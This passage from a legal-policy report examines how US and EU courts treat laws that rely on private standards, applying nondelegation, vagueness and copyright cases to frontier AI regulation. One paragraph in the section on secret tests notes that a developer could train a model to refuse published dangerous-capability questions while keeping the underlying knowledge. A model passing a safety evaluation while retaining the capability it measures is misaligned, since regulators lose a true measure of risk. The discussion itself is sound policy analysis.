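Some of the theory's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. An investigator can discover that an agent lied about an investment, but there is no agreed way to check whether the risk from an AI model was acceptable. The theory also applies only if companies expect the government to act, and they did not expect this of the European Commission when its AI standards ran late.

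Mueller and Yoo favour private standards partly because agencies lack money and experts, but this also somewhat weakens their argument, because an agency without either will struggle to threaten to impose a better standard. It can still threaten something cruder, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's Fable 5.

Self-regulation may also weaken an existing check. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) found in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that a self-regulator's investigations can displace the penalties of a bad reputation and leave customers worse off. If a certificate from a standards body had that effect on AI customers, the developers at 7 and 9 in the illustration would have less reason to stay there.

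### Who has to prove capture

An industry's help in writing a rule does not prove that the rule is captured. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), hold that critics have to show capture rather than presume it. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), an essay in the online publication ProMarket, calls Stigler's most famous sentence an overclaim. It accepts that political distortion is common but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it treats.

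To show capture, a critic would have to identify a rule that would have served the public better, establish that the text moved away from it, and trace the change to the industry's efforts. A list of who sat on the committee is not enough. The complaint about the providers' workshops on the European code of practice fails at the last step. Industry control proves even less in a self-regulatory organisation, where *Double Deference in Administrative Law* describes it as "an intentional design choice".

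This burden is fair for someone who accuses an existing body of capture, but a legislature designing a new body need not meet it. The legislature can give outsiders seats or a public official a veto without evidence that anyone has misbehaved, and if it waited for proof, the industry might already have written the rules.

Theory also gives too many explanations for the same behaviour. A leading developer that supports a strict standard may fear a catastrophe, hope to burden smaller competitors or want to head off something stricter. Or it may already meet the standard and have nothing to lose. Its public statements would probably be the same in each case. Better evidence would be whether the developer would let competitors meet the requirement in another way, and whether it kept doing more than the standard required after the standard became law.

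## Court rulings on delegating law-making to private bodies

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not give private parties law-making power unless it keeps control of how they use it. American courts can strike down a delegation that breaks this rule without proof that the private body has abused its power. In federal cases, judges base the doctrine mainly on the opening of Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. State laws such as California's SB 53 fall under the state's own constitution instead, and state courts differ on how much a legislature may leave to an outside body.

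### The industry codes of the 1930s

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and breaking a code became a crime once the President had approved it. A jury convicted the Schechter brothers, who sold poultry in Brooklyn, of offences under the local poultry code, including selling an unfit chicken. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that Congress could not give trade associations this power on the grounds that they knew their own industries best, because such a delegation was "unknown to our law". The President's approval didn't make the codes valid, because Congress had given him no standard for deciding which ones to approve. Courts now require only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle", which Van Arsdale and Frazier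 describe as a lenient test in practice.

*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a law that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of most of the miners. The agreement then bound every other mine, and no official had to approve it. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the power went to private persons whose interests often conflicted with those of others in the same business. The judges seem to have worried more about some producers imposing costs on the rest than about weak rules.

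Congress then rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards "function subordinately to" the commission, which had authority over their work. Most later disputes have been about how much control an agency must keep, and over which decisions.

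### A federal rule tied to actuaries' standards

The federal case most relevant to AI standards arose from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Many states pay private insurers a fixed monthly rate for each patient, and the federal government shares the cost only if the rate is "actuarially sound". In 2002 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule requiring an actuary to certify each rate and to follow the practice standards of the Actuarial Standards Board, a private organisation.

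The rule did not specify an edition of the actuarial standards. It required a certificate from an actuary, who had to follow whichever standards of the profession were current. The rule therefore worked much like a dynamic reference, although federal agencies are supposed to incorporate only fixed editions.

In 2010 Congress taxed health insurers but exempted government bodies. In 2015 the Actuarial Standards Board, a private body, published a standard requiring the rates that states paid Medicaid insurers to cover the insurers' taxes. States were in effect paying a tax Congress had exempted them from, and six of them sued. A district court agreed that the Department of Health and Human Services had unlawfully delegated its power to the Board, and ordered the United States to pay the states more than $479 million.

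The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, reversed that judgment in *Texas v. Rettig*. Haynes (2021), writing for a three-judge panel, gave two reasons. First, HHS had delegated nothing, because an agency may make its approval depend on an outsider's judgement if that judgement is reasonably connected to the agency's own decision, and actuaries plainly know about actuarial soundness. Second, even if HHS had delegated power, it kept enough control. It had accepted the Board's standards when it made the rule, its own actuaries checked the data and methods behind each certified rate, and it could still refuse a contract. A state that disliked the Board's standards could also ask HHS to repeal the rule.

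The panel added that HHS's actuaries had always required rates to cover taxes, so the Board's 2015 standard had changed nothing. That makes the case a weaker precedent for cases in which a private body changes what the law requires.

The full Fifth Circuit voted eleven to five against rehearing *Texas v. Rettig* (2021). Judge James Ho, writing for the five dissenters, argued that HHS had made "a one-time decision to hand the private parties a blank check" instead of reviewing the Board's standards as they came out. If a private actuary refused to certify a rate, he wrote, the agency never saw it. He also argued that the power to repeal the rule couldn't count as supervision, because an agency can always repeal its own rules, so no delegation would ever be unlawful if that were enough.

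The panel had warned that a ruling for the states would endanger more than a thousand federal regulations that incorporate private standards. Ho replied that those regulations legitimately adopt fixed texts that already exist. Ho's argument is stronger here, because an official who accepted the Board's standards in 2002 could not have considered a text written in 2015. The panel's stronger point is that HHS examined each certified rate itself.

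The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Texas v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, in 2022. Alito (2022) wrote a separate statement, which Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined. He thought a private group had made what was "essentially a legislative determination", which cost the states hundreds of millions of dollars. He agreed "reluctantly" to deny review because Congress had since repealed the tax and the deadline for challenging the 2002 rule might have passed. He wrote that the Court should take a suitable case if the Board's decisions had any future effect. The statement is not a precedent, but three justices supported it, one fewer than the four needed to accept a case.

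### Control over rules and penalties

In 2020 Congress authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the Federal Trade Commission. The Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022. When the dispute returned to the court, Judge Duncan explained that the Authority's rulemaking had not been subordinate to the Commission, which could reject a rule that conflicted with the statute but not one it merely thought unwise.

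Congress responded by letting the Commission change the Authority's rules. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted that fix but found a second fault: the Authority could investigate people and bring charges with too little supervision until the end of a case. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had upheld the amended law in 2023.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) also concerned penalties. FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers, had tried to expel a firm through a fast-track procedure. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. barred the expulsion until the SEC, which supervises FINRA, had a chance to review the decision, because an expelled firm could go out of business before any government official looked at its case. The order did not affect FINRA's other powers.

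In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the financing of a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company forecasts the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecasts to set what telecoms companies must pay. If the FCC does nothing for fourteen days, the proposed figure takes effect. The Court reasoned that the company only advises and the FCC decides. It also rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that two lawful delegations, one from Congress to the agency and one from the agency to the company, could be unlawful in combination. That weakens Ho's dissent, which relied partly on a "toxic combination" of features. Three days later, the Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's 2024 horseracing judgment and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the case.

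*Consumers' Research* supports the use of supervised private bodies, and it suggests that an agency may approve some things by staying silent. But the private company in that case forecast telephone subsidies, which leaves much less room for policy choices than writing a rule on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the company could not punish anyone.

### State courts and the "most recent edition"

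State courts have often considered dynamic reference in claims by injured workers. Many states measure permanent injuries with a manual from the American Medical Association (AMA), which gives each impairment a percentage. A new edition can change what a worker receives. In *Johnson v. U.S. Food Service*, a Kansas delivery driver had hurt his neck pulling at a frozen trailer door. According to the Kansas Court of Appeals, the manual's fourth edition would have rated him 25% impaired, for an award of $61,713.70, but the sixth rated him 6%, for $14,810.80. Two doctors testified that no advance in medicine justified the difference.

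| State | Edition named in the law | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | "Most recent" | This includes future editions, so the provision is invalid |
| Oklahoma | "Current" | This means the edition in force at enactment, so the provision is valid |
| New Mexico | "Most recent" | Valid, even though the AMA revises the manual |
| Arizona | "Most recent", in an agency's rule | An appeal court applied the newest edition and found no unlawful delegation |
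| Kansas | Sixth | Valid as a starting point for medical opinion |

The Pennsylvania case began when Mary Ann Protz injured her knee at work. A doctor rated her 10% impaired under the manual's sixth edition. Because this was below 50%, her employer could ask to limit her future benefits to 500 weeks. The manual was in its fourth edition when the legislature passed the law in 1996.

In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (Wecht, 2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the legislature may adopt an existing standard, but may not adopt later versions "sight unseen" without giving the outside body adequate criteria to follow. The American Medical Association (AMA) could have revised its impairment manual every ten years or every ten weeks, or written a formula under which almost nobody reached the law's 50% impairment threshold. The AMA did not have to hold hearings, take public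 comments or give reasons. The court had no reason to think the AMA had behaved badly, but said that this made no difference. Justice Baer (2017) dissented because he did not think the law gave the AMA any legislative power. In 2018, the legislature passed a new version of the law that named the manual's sixth edition.

In a footnote, Wecht doubted that a legislature could solve the problem by giving the AMA instructions, because the First Amendment limits how much the government can dictate what a private organisation publishes. A state could face the same difficulty if it tried to tell an industry body what to write in its AI standards. Choosing which standards to adopt is much easier.

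In *Hill v. American Medical Response* (2018), the Oklahoma Supreme Court avoided striking down its state's law by reading it differently. A paramedic had torn a shoulder muscle lifting a patient, and his doctor rated him at 31.8% under the fifth edition of the rating manual but 8% under the sixth. The court agreed with Pennsylvania that a reference to future editions would be unconstitutional, so it took "current edition" to mean the sixth, which was current when the law passed. North Dakota's Supreme Court had done the same in 1997. This reading kept the statute valid but tied it to the sixth edition, so a worker hurt in Oklahoma in 2040 would be rated under a manual from 2008 unless the legislature had changed the law by then.

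In *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital*, New Mexico's Supreme Court did accept a dynamic reference to the AMA's manual for rating impairment. The lead claimant was a nurse with a back injury whose doctor had rated her impairment at zero. Baca (1996) collected reasons from other states' courts for allowing such references. The AMA was a well-known independent authority on a technical subject, and legislatures lacked the time and expertise to write such a manual. The manual also had other uses, so the AMA was not deliberately making law for New Mexico by revising it. Baca also cited a Wisconsin case that upheld a definition of "drug" tied to the Pharmacopoeia, much like the federal definition that a New Jersey judge later refused to read literally.

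The Kansas law in *Johnson* named a fixed edition of the AMA Guides, the sixth, so the decision does not endorse dynamic reference. The driver argued that the sixth edition left injured workers without an adequate remedy. The Court of Appeals agreed, but the Kansas Supreme Court reversed it in 2021. *Kansas Supreme Court Says Use of 6th Edition of AMA Guides* (2021) reports that the judges required a rating "based on" the sixth edition only to start from it, and held that competent medical evidence still decided the result. This reading turned wording that looked mandatory into something closer to a soft reference. Kansas courts later sent a case back because the compensation board had apparently relied on a doctor's opinion taken exclusively from the sixth edition.

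### California and New York

In California, a law delegates too much if it fails to settle the basic policy, to set standards for carrying it out, or to provide safeguards against arbitrary rules and favouritism. SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine* sets out this test and suggests that the state's courts may not always apply it rigorously.

Courts have accepted some benchmarks that change over time. Tobriner (1968), in *Kugler v. Yocum*, upheld an ordinance that set certain city employees' pay at no less than the average in a neighbouring city and county. Like "industry-consensus best practices", this measured one party's duty by what others did. But the neighbours had to pay those wages themselves, so they had no reason to set them too high. Frontier developers, by contrast, each save money if the industry's safeguards become weaker.

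Under California's traditional rule, the legislature may adopt another government's existing regulations but not its future ones, though the courts have made exceptions. Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that cause cancer, including those on a list that the World Health Organization's cancer agency keeps updating. A state appeal court upheld the use of this list in 2018, according to a summary by the law firm Severson. An expert agency with no commercial interest is a much safer source of future rules than a group of regulated companies.

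The courts were stricter when a private body claimed a right to have its text adopted. In *International Assn. of Plumbing etc. Officials v. California Building Stds. Com* (1997), an association that published a mechanical code argued that the state's building commission had to adopt it. The California Court of Appeal said this would give a private organisation a veto over state regulation.

California has a practical alternative for building standards. *Health and Safety Code section 18928* (Public.Law) requires state agencies that use a model code to adopt or propose its newest edition within a year of publication, and lets them amend it first. This keeps the law fairly up to date, but an official must review each edition before it binds anyone.

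New York's constitution also restricts incorporation by reference. Article III, section 16 (New York State Senate, *Existing law not to be made applicable by reference*) bars an act from making "any existing law" part of itself "except by inserting it in such act", so that legislators can see what they are voting for. A state law to enforce the industry codes of the 1930s also tested this rule, and New York's highest court struck the law down in *Darweger v. Staats* (1935). The same court later objected to a statute that applied to one education board all the laws that governed another, including future ones, calling the reference "entirely too vague" (New York Court of Appeals, 1938).

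A private standard is not "existing law", so the clause probably doesn't affect the RAISE Act's reference to standards and best practices. The Act's equivalence provision, which lets a developer report incidents under federal rules instead of the state's, is more open to challenge because those rules may be law and the Act does not reproduce them. The state could reply that no developer has to use those rules and that a state agency decides which ones qualify. The agency also has a continuing duty to revoke unsuitable designations, which is better supervision than the mere power to repeal that Ho dismissed in *Rettig*.

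### Soft references and undefined "best practices"

A law that only requires developers to describe how they use industry standards delegates very little. A standards committee cannot change a developer's duty by publishing a new standard, because the developer can still explain why it does something else. A more likely constitutional objection is that the law is too vague. Due process, which binds both the states and the federal government, requires a law that imposes penalties to give fair notice of what it forbids.

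In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court found an Oklahoma law too vague to enforce. The law made it a crime for contractors on public works to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality. Wages varied from one employer to another, and the law didn't specify which of them was the current rate or how far the locality extended. California's phrase "industry-consensus best practices" leaves similar gaps.

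The Court did accept technical terms whose meaning is well known in the trade. "Generally accepted accounting principles" would pass on that ground, but the "generally accepted auditing standards" that Illinois requires for frontier AI might not, because they haven't been written yet. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that courts also tolerate vaguer wording when the penalty is civil and falls on businesses, which can study a law and ask the regulator what it means. Frontier developers can afford legal advice to help them do this.

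SB 53 mostly avoids the problem because it holds a developer to its own framework. A developer would struggle to argue that its own promises were too vague, but if they are, the state will have trouble proving that the developer broke them.

A law that punished developers for failing to *follow* best practices would be much easier to attack. Courts might save it by judging developers against what the industry actually does. The Fifth Circuit took this approach in *B & B Insulation v. OSHRC* (1978), a case about a general federal duty to make workers wear appropriate protective equipment. An employer that followed its industry's custom was normally safe from penalties unless it knew that more was necessary. The court said that if the government wanted better than customary practice, it should write a specific rule. Some other appeal courts gave custom less weight. But the need for fair notice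 pushes judges towards reading "best practices" as whatever the industry already does, even where the legislature hoped for more.

### A binding reference to an industry body's current standard

A state could require developers to meet the current testing standard of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning. Under the reasoning in *Protz*, that law would fail unless it set adequate criteria for the Authority's decisions. Oklahoma's judges would probably limit the law to the edition that existed when it passed, which would leave no standard to enforce if the Authority had published nothing by then.

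Even the New Mexico decision offers little support. The court relied on the AMA's independence and on the manual having purposes separate from the state law, whereas the Authority's founders would write rules for their own conduct, knowing that the state would enforce them. Developers outside the group, such as Meta, could also quote *Carter Coal*'s objection to letting companies regulate competitors whose interests conflict with their own.

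Congress might have more freedom than a state legislature, since it has already tied the definition of a drug to future editions of a private compendium. But the three justices who signed the 2022 statement would presumably want to examine a similar clause on AI. *Rettig* gives some protection to a federal scheme in which an official reviews each result. The FRONTIER Act's auditors, who must use "generally accepted" methods, would be in much the same position as the actuaries, and the clause would be safer if officials checked the auditors' work closely.

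If a safe harbour follows a standard as amended, the body that writes the standard can later weaken it and so take away claims from people whom a model injures. Those people have not agreed to this, and no legislator has voted on the change in the law. The same cases would give them a plausible argument against it, even though a safe harbour doesn't force any developer to follow the standard.

The safest fix is for a public official to adopt each edition of a standard, as California's agencies do with building codes, though this is slower. A legislature could also use a rebuttable presumption instead of a binding rule, but that gives developers less certainty.

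### A self-regulatory organisation with an approving agency

*Adkins* would support a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI if a federal agency approved every rule before it took effect. After the horseracing cases, it would be prudent for Congress to let the agency change the rules as well. Thomas accepts that some courts seem to require this, though he notes that the SEC seldom edits the rules of the bodies it supervises. He worries that a politicised agency could use the power to take over the drafting, so he would limit its edits to listed subjects and let courts review disputes.

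Penalties need supervision as well. Thomas would let the agency enforce the rules alongside the private body, because exclusive private enforcement would raise constitutional problems. His plan would also require a model to pass safety tests before deployment. *Alpine* concerned the expulsion of a broker, but a developer that couldn't release its main product for months might argue that its situation was just as serious. A quick appeal to the agency would answer much of that argument, and the model could stay off the market during the appeal.

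The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets, argues that FINRA itself violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, both in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) and in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The clause requires the President to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and lets Congress allow a simpler procedure only for inferior ones. FINRA's staff write rules, examine firms and enforce federal law, but none of them holds such an appointment. Better supervision would not remove this objection. Morgan acknowledges that the SEC can already approve, edit or veto FINRA's rules, but doesn't think that is enough.

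Thomas's plan, published a week before Morgan's article, does not discuss appointments. The natural reply is that the organisation is private and that properly appointed officials at the agency have the last word. Another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, accepted much of this reasoning in 1952. As Haynes notes, it found no unlawful delegation to a private body because the SEC could reject the body's rules and review its disciplinary decisions. But that case was about delegation, so it doesn't settle whether people who exercise so much federal power need an appointment. The court in *Alpine* left that question undecided.

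The objection is a particular problem for Thomas's design, which would let only the board remove governors so that a president can't pressure them. Morgan considers the arrangement unlawful because it puts power beyond the president's control. Congress could partly answer his objection by having the private body draft rules and examine models while appointed officials sign every binding rule and penalty. The agency would then need more of the expertise that the private body was supposed to supply.

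## Court rulings on copyright, public access and judicial review of standards

A legislature that lawfully adopts a private standard may still be enforcing a text that people have to buy. Many standards bodies fund their work by selling the documents. In *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.*, Judge Restrepo (2026) wrote that ASTM International, an American body that writes standards for many industries, gets about 70% of its revenue this way. A standards body could lose some of that money if anyone may copy a standard once a law mentions it, but if nobody may, a builder could be liable for breaking a rule he had to pay a private organisation to read.

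American courts have mostly asked whether someone who already has a standard may post it online, while European courts have asked whether the public can demand a copy from the authorities. The difference matters little for a standard that anyone can buy, such as one on steel pipes, but it would matter a great deal for a confidential AI test, because permission to copy a document is useless to someone who can't get hold of it.

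### Who can own the text of a law

Peter Veeck bought a model building code on disk and posted it on his website about north Texas as the law of two small towns that had adopted it. When the code's publisher told him to stop, Veeck sued for a ruling that he had not infringed its copyright. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), the full Fifth Circuit ruled for Veeck. It held that the publisher kept its copyright in the text as a model code, but that the text also became law when the towns enacted it, and the law cannot be copyrighted.

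The Fifth Circuit limited its ruling against copyright in enacted standards to a code that was written to be enacted. The judges distinguished laws that refer to an outside standard with uses of its own. A testing standard that AI developers would follow even if no law required it looks more like the outside standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reads the ruling more broadly than the judges wrote it. In a text that Currier reposts, it says the court held that standards lose copyright when a law incorporates them.

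In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Georgia can't hold copyright in the notes it publishes alongside its statutes, such as summaries of court decisions. A private publisher had drafted the notes for a state commission, and Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts legal materials online, posted them without permission. The Court reasoned that legislators can't hold copyright in what they write as part of their job, even if it has no legal force, and that the commission was in effect an arm of the legislature.

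That test depends on who wrote the text, so it does not directly cover a private committee's standard. Who writes a frontier AI standard also largely determines whether it has copyright. Federal law gives no copyright in the work of federal employees, so anyone could copy a testing standard written by staff of the Commerce Department's AI centre. The same text written by the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would normally have copyright.

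### Fair use, factor by factor

Two other appeals courts have relied on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and avoided deciding whether standards lose their copyright.

ASTM and two other standards bodies sued the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org for posting hundreds of their standards. A trial judge ordered it to stop, but in 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sent the case back so that fair use could be considered more fully. In 2023 the appeals court held that the nonprofit could post 184 standards that laws had directly incorporated.

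UpCodes, a company with a searchable database of building codes, began posting ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium in April 2024. Philadelphia's building code adopts a model code that refers to all ten. On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, refused to make UpCodes take the standards down while the lawsuit continues. The court decided only who will probably win, so the ruling is not a final judgment. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use, and Judge Restrepo followed the D.C. Circuit on most of them.

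The purpose of the copying favoured the websites. ASTM publishes standards to tell an industry about current best practice, whereas the websites publish them to show what the law is. They therefore post old editions that are still in force, and UpCodes makes users choose a city or state before it shows them a standard. UpCodes is a for-profit company, but it charges for tools such as annotation, not for the standards themselves, so Restrepo thought its commercial status did little to help either side.

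The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that the court confused UpCodes's stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying. The court considered what the website does as well as its mission statement. Still, an engineer checking how thick a steel pile must be would use ASTM's copy and UpCodes's copy the same way, and Restrepo conceded that the purposes overlap somewhat.

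The nature of the work also favoured copying, because copyright protects facts less strongly than fiction and technical standards are mostly factual.

Copying a whole work normally counts against the copier, but both courts accepted it here because the laws had given legal effect to whole standards. ASTM argued that UpCodes should at least have left out non-mandatory notes and appendices. Restrepo answered with the example of the standard for steel piles. Its binding part allows a wall to be up to 12.5% thinner than its nominal thickness, but the table of minimum thicknesses is in an appendix. An engineer could calculate those minimums from the 12.5% limit, but other standards are presumably harder to apply without their appendices.

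Neither court found clear evidence of harm to the market, the last factor. Although free copies compete with paid ones, UpCodes was mostly giving away texts that few people still bought, because ASTM had revised nine of the ten standards since the model code adopted them, and sales of individual copies had dropped once the newer editions appeared. ASTM's evidence didn't show how many subscribers had cancelled, or how much of its revenue came from standards that are also law. Restrepo weighed the benefit of public access to the law against the risk that a standards body short of money would write fewer or worse standards, and called the factor "equivocal".

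That reasoning depends on the law citing outdated editions. Under a dynamic reference, the newest edition would be the law, and a website could give away the text that ASTM's customers want. This would do more harm to the sales of ASTM and any other body whose standards the law cites this way.

Restrepo noted that UpCodes may not copy any standard that a code "merely" mentions, because the scope of the reference determines how much of the standard becomes law. California's SB 53 makes only a soft reference to standards, requiring developers to describe how they incorporate them but giving no particular standard legal effect. A website that relied on SB 53 to post ISO 42001 would have a weak defence against a copyright claim.

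### The Pro Codes Act

The Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress, would let a standard keep its copyright after a law incorporates it, provided that anyone can read the standard free on a public website. Four senators from both parties reintroduced the bill in March 2026 after earlier versions had failed in several Congresses, according to IPWatchdog's *As 'Pro Codes Act' is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, the House version would allow a standards body to require readers to open a free account, and would place the burden of proof on anyone who accuses the body of breaking the conditions. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on 21 April 2026, two weeks after the UpCodes ruling.

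Keith Kupferschmid, who heads the Copyright Alliance, says there is a "grave risk" that standards bodies could not maintain the quality of their work without effective copyright. *Testimony of Jonathan Band on Behalf of the Library Copyright Alliance* (Band, 2026) opposes the Pro Codes Act. Band's main objections, as summarized in *Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act*, are that the bill would confirm private ownership of texts that are now law and write the bodies' restrictive read-only access into statute. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, itself a standards body, opposes the bill for nearly the opposite reason, warning in *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026) that it would weaken the copyright that pays for safety standards.

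Both objections are plausible. Tushnet (2024) reports in *For-profit company can republish ASTM standards incorporated by reference into law* that ASTM already has an online reading room, but it covers only standards in federal law and visitors can't print or download them. The standards UpCodes posted had not been free online before. The bill would therefore help people who must follow a state or city law and have no free copy. It would help less where a site like UpCodes already gives them one they can search and copy, and it might make such sites harder to defend in court.

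### European standards as part of EU law

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which made it swell, and the building cracked. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such rock, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether it had the power to interpret the standard. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it did. A private body had written the standard, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and citation in the Official Journal gave the text legal effects. According to *When the technical meets the political*, lawyers had until then seen such standards as self-regulation that courts did not examine. They were now "part of the law of the Union". Irish law, not the standard, still governed the companies' contract dispute.

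Public.Resource.Org and another nonprofit, Right to Know, then asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that supported EU rules on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused to release them because of the standards bodies' copyright (Verfassungsblog, 2024). EU institutions may withhold a document to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice found such an interest because people need to be able to read standards that form part of EU law. The Court did not adopt its Advocate General's broader proposal to deny harmonised standards copyright altogether. Danish Standards welcomed that outcome in *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024).

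The European Commission now directs people who request these standards to a website where they can get them after logging in. The standards bodies still rely on income from sales, so *Is it really all about the money* predicts profound consequences for them.

### A standard that measured cigarettes wrongly

The tobacco cases show that a free standard can still be a bad one. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them using ISO standards. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that the method understates what smokers inhale, because their fingers and lips cover part of the filter, which the measuring machine leaves uncovered. The campaign site TabakNee says in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* that real emissions average two to three times the measured level.

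In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the ISO method was valid. It ruled that authorities could enforce the method against manufacturers, who had access to the standards, but not against the public, because the EU had never published the standards in the Official Journal. A Rotterdam court then held that the ISO standards did not bind the foundation and that their method was inconsistent with the directive.

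A further appeal took the case back to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 21 April 2026. The foundation had by then read the official ISO texts, so it could no longer use their lack of publication to demand a different test, and it lost its attempt to replace the method. The Court also held that the public must have free access to ISO standards that EU law makes mandatory, and that the EU must pay for that access (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026).

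CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the ruling because it "leaves untouched" the protection of copyright. The Court's *Monthly case law digest* (2026) states that the public interest in disclosure must prevail over the standards body's intellectual property rights. Both accounts can be right, because a standards body could probably still sue a rival that printed and sold its text, but it can't use copyright to stop the Commission from giving the text to someone who asks.

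ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, have sued the Commission for releasing their standards. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission failed to consult them, consider separately whether the public interest covers international standards as well as harmonised ones, or assess the effect on international relations. The EU's General Court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. The April judgment weakens the second argument wherever EU law makes an ISO standard compulsory, but it gives no obvious right to free copies of ISO 42001, which the Commission rejected for the AI Act.

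### Interpreting a standard and annulling one

Since the *James Elliott* case, the Court of Justice has been able to decide what a harmonised standard means, and national courts must follow its interpretation. If a company and a regulator disagreed about a clause in EN 18286, the quality management standard for AI, the Court could therefore make the final decision on what the clause means.

Annulling a standard is harder. The EU treaties let the Court annul acts of EU institutions, and CEN is not one. A challenger would have to attack the Commission's decision to cite the standard, or the law that refers to it, as happened in the 2022 tobacco case. A successful challenge would end the standard's legal effect, but CEN could still sell it as a voluntary document. Winning would also be difficult, because judges usually defer to the Commission on technical questions and would look for a clear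 error rather than consider whether a better test exists.

The code of practice for general-purpose models is free to read, but there is less reason to treat it as part of EU law because it creates no presumption of conformity. Someone who thinks the code is too weak might do better to challenge the Commission's finding that it is adequate, though it isn't clear that a court would hear the case.

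Similarly, American courts can interpret a standard that a regulation incorporates, and they can set aside the regulation, but they can't make the private body that wrote the standard change it.

### Tests that nobody may read

Copyright will probably cause less trouble for frontier AI than secrecy. If a standards body sold a frontier testing standard to fifty buyers at $300 each, it would earn $15,000, barely enough to employ an engineer for a week at the salary Thomas estimates. Developers or governments would have to fund the work, so they might as well make the standard public.

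However, some of the text may be too dangerous to publish. Questions that test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain useful hints. Publication can also spoil a test. A developer could train its model to refuse those questions while leaving the related knowledge in place, or the questions could end up in the training data by accident. Either way, the score would no longer be a useful measure of the model. These are good reasons for secrecy that seldom apply to a standard for building materials.

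The case for openness is that outsiders find mistakes. Because the Dutch foundation knew how the cigarette test worked, it could argue that the test was wrong. If a secret AI test similarly missed dangerous abilities, developers and their auditors would be best placed to notice, but a developer whose model had passed would have little reason to complain. Secrecy also makes it easier to claim that publishing a test would be dangerous when it would only be embarrassing. SB 53 lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets as well as public safety, though they must describe and justify what they remove.

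US and EU law both leave some room for tests that only developers see. In the US, an agency generally can't enforce an unpublished rule against a person unless that person had actual and timely notice of its terms. Giving the test to each developer would satisfy that condition. In the EU, security is a stronger ground than copyright for withholding a document, because the public interest in disclosure can't override the exception for public security. But the April 2026 judgment requires free access to ISO standards that EU law makes mandatory, and the Court has not yet had to decide how that requirement applies to a standard that would be dangerous to publish.

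Read-only websites solve the copyright problem but don't keep dangerous questions secret, since a reader can memorise or photograph them. A secure room for vetted scientists would be safer, but a body run by developers shouldn't choose the scientists on its own.

Government purchase of the rights has a similar limit, because the government would still have to keep a dangerous test secret. For an ordinary standard, a purchase would let everyone read the text while still paying the body that wrote it, and the 2026 judgment already makes the EU responsible for the cost of access. A purchase might also avoid a dispute over compensation if incorporation destroyed a private copyright, an issue that the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) discusses under the US Constitution's Takings Clause.

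Public summaries are more promising, provided they contain the rule itself and not just a description. A legislature could require the standards body to publish the risk it is testing for, the procedure, the scoring method and the pass mark, and to keep only the questions secret. Even then, the questions would partly determine how strict the law was, so they would affect what the published rule meant in practice, like the table in the steel standard's appendix. Suppose a model passes if it answers fewer than 20% of the questions correctly. The same model might score 15% on a hard set and 40% on an easier one, so whoever chose the set would decide whether the company could release the model.

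Vetted outsiders could check each set of questions against models whose abilities they already knew, and publish the results without the questions. The standards body could also replace the questions regularly and publish the harmless ones from old sets. Outsiders would find some mistakes only after a model had passed, but that is better than never finding them.

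## Court rulings on liability for writing and following standards

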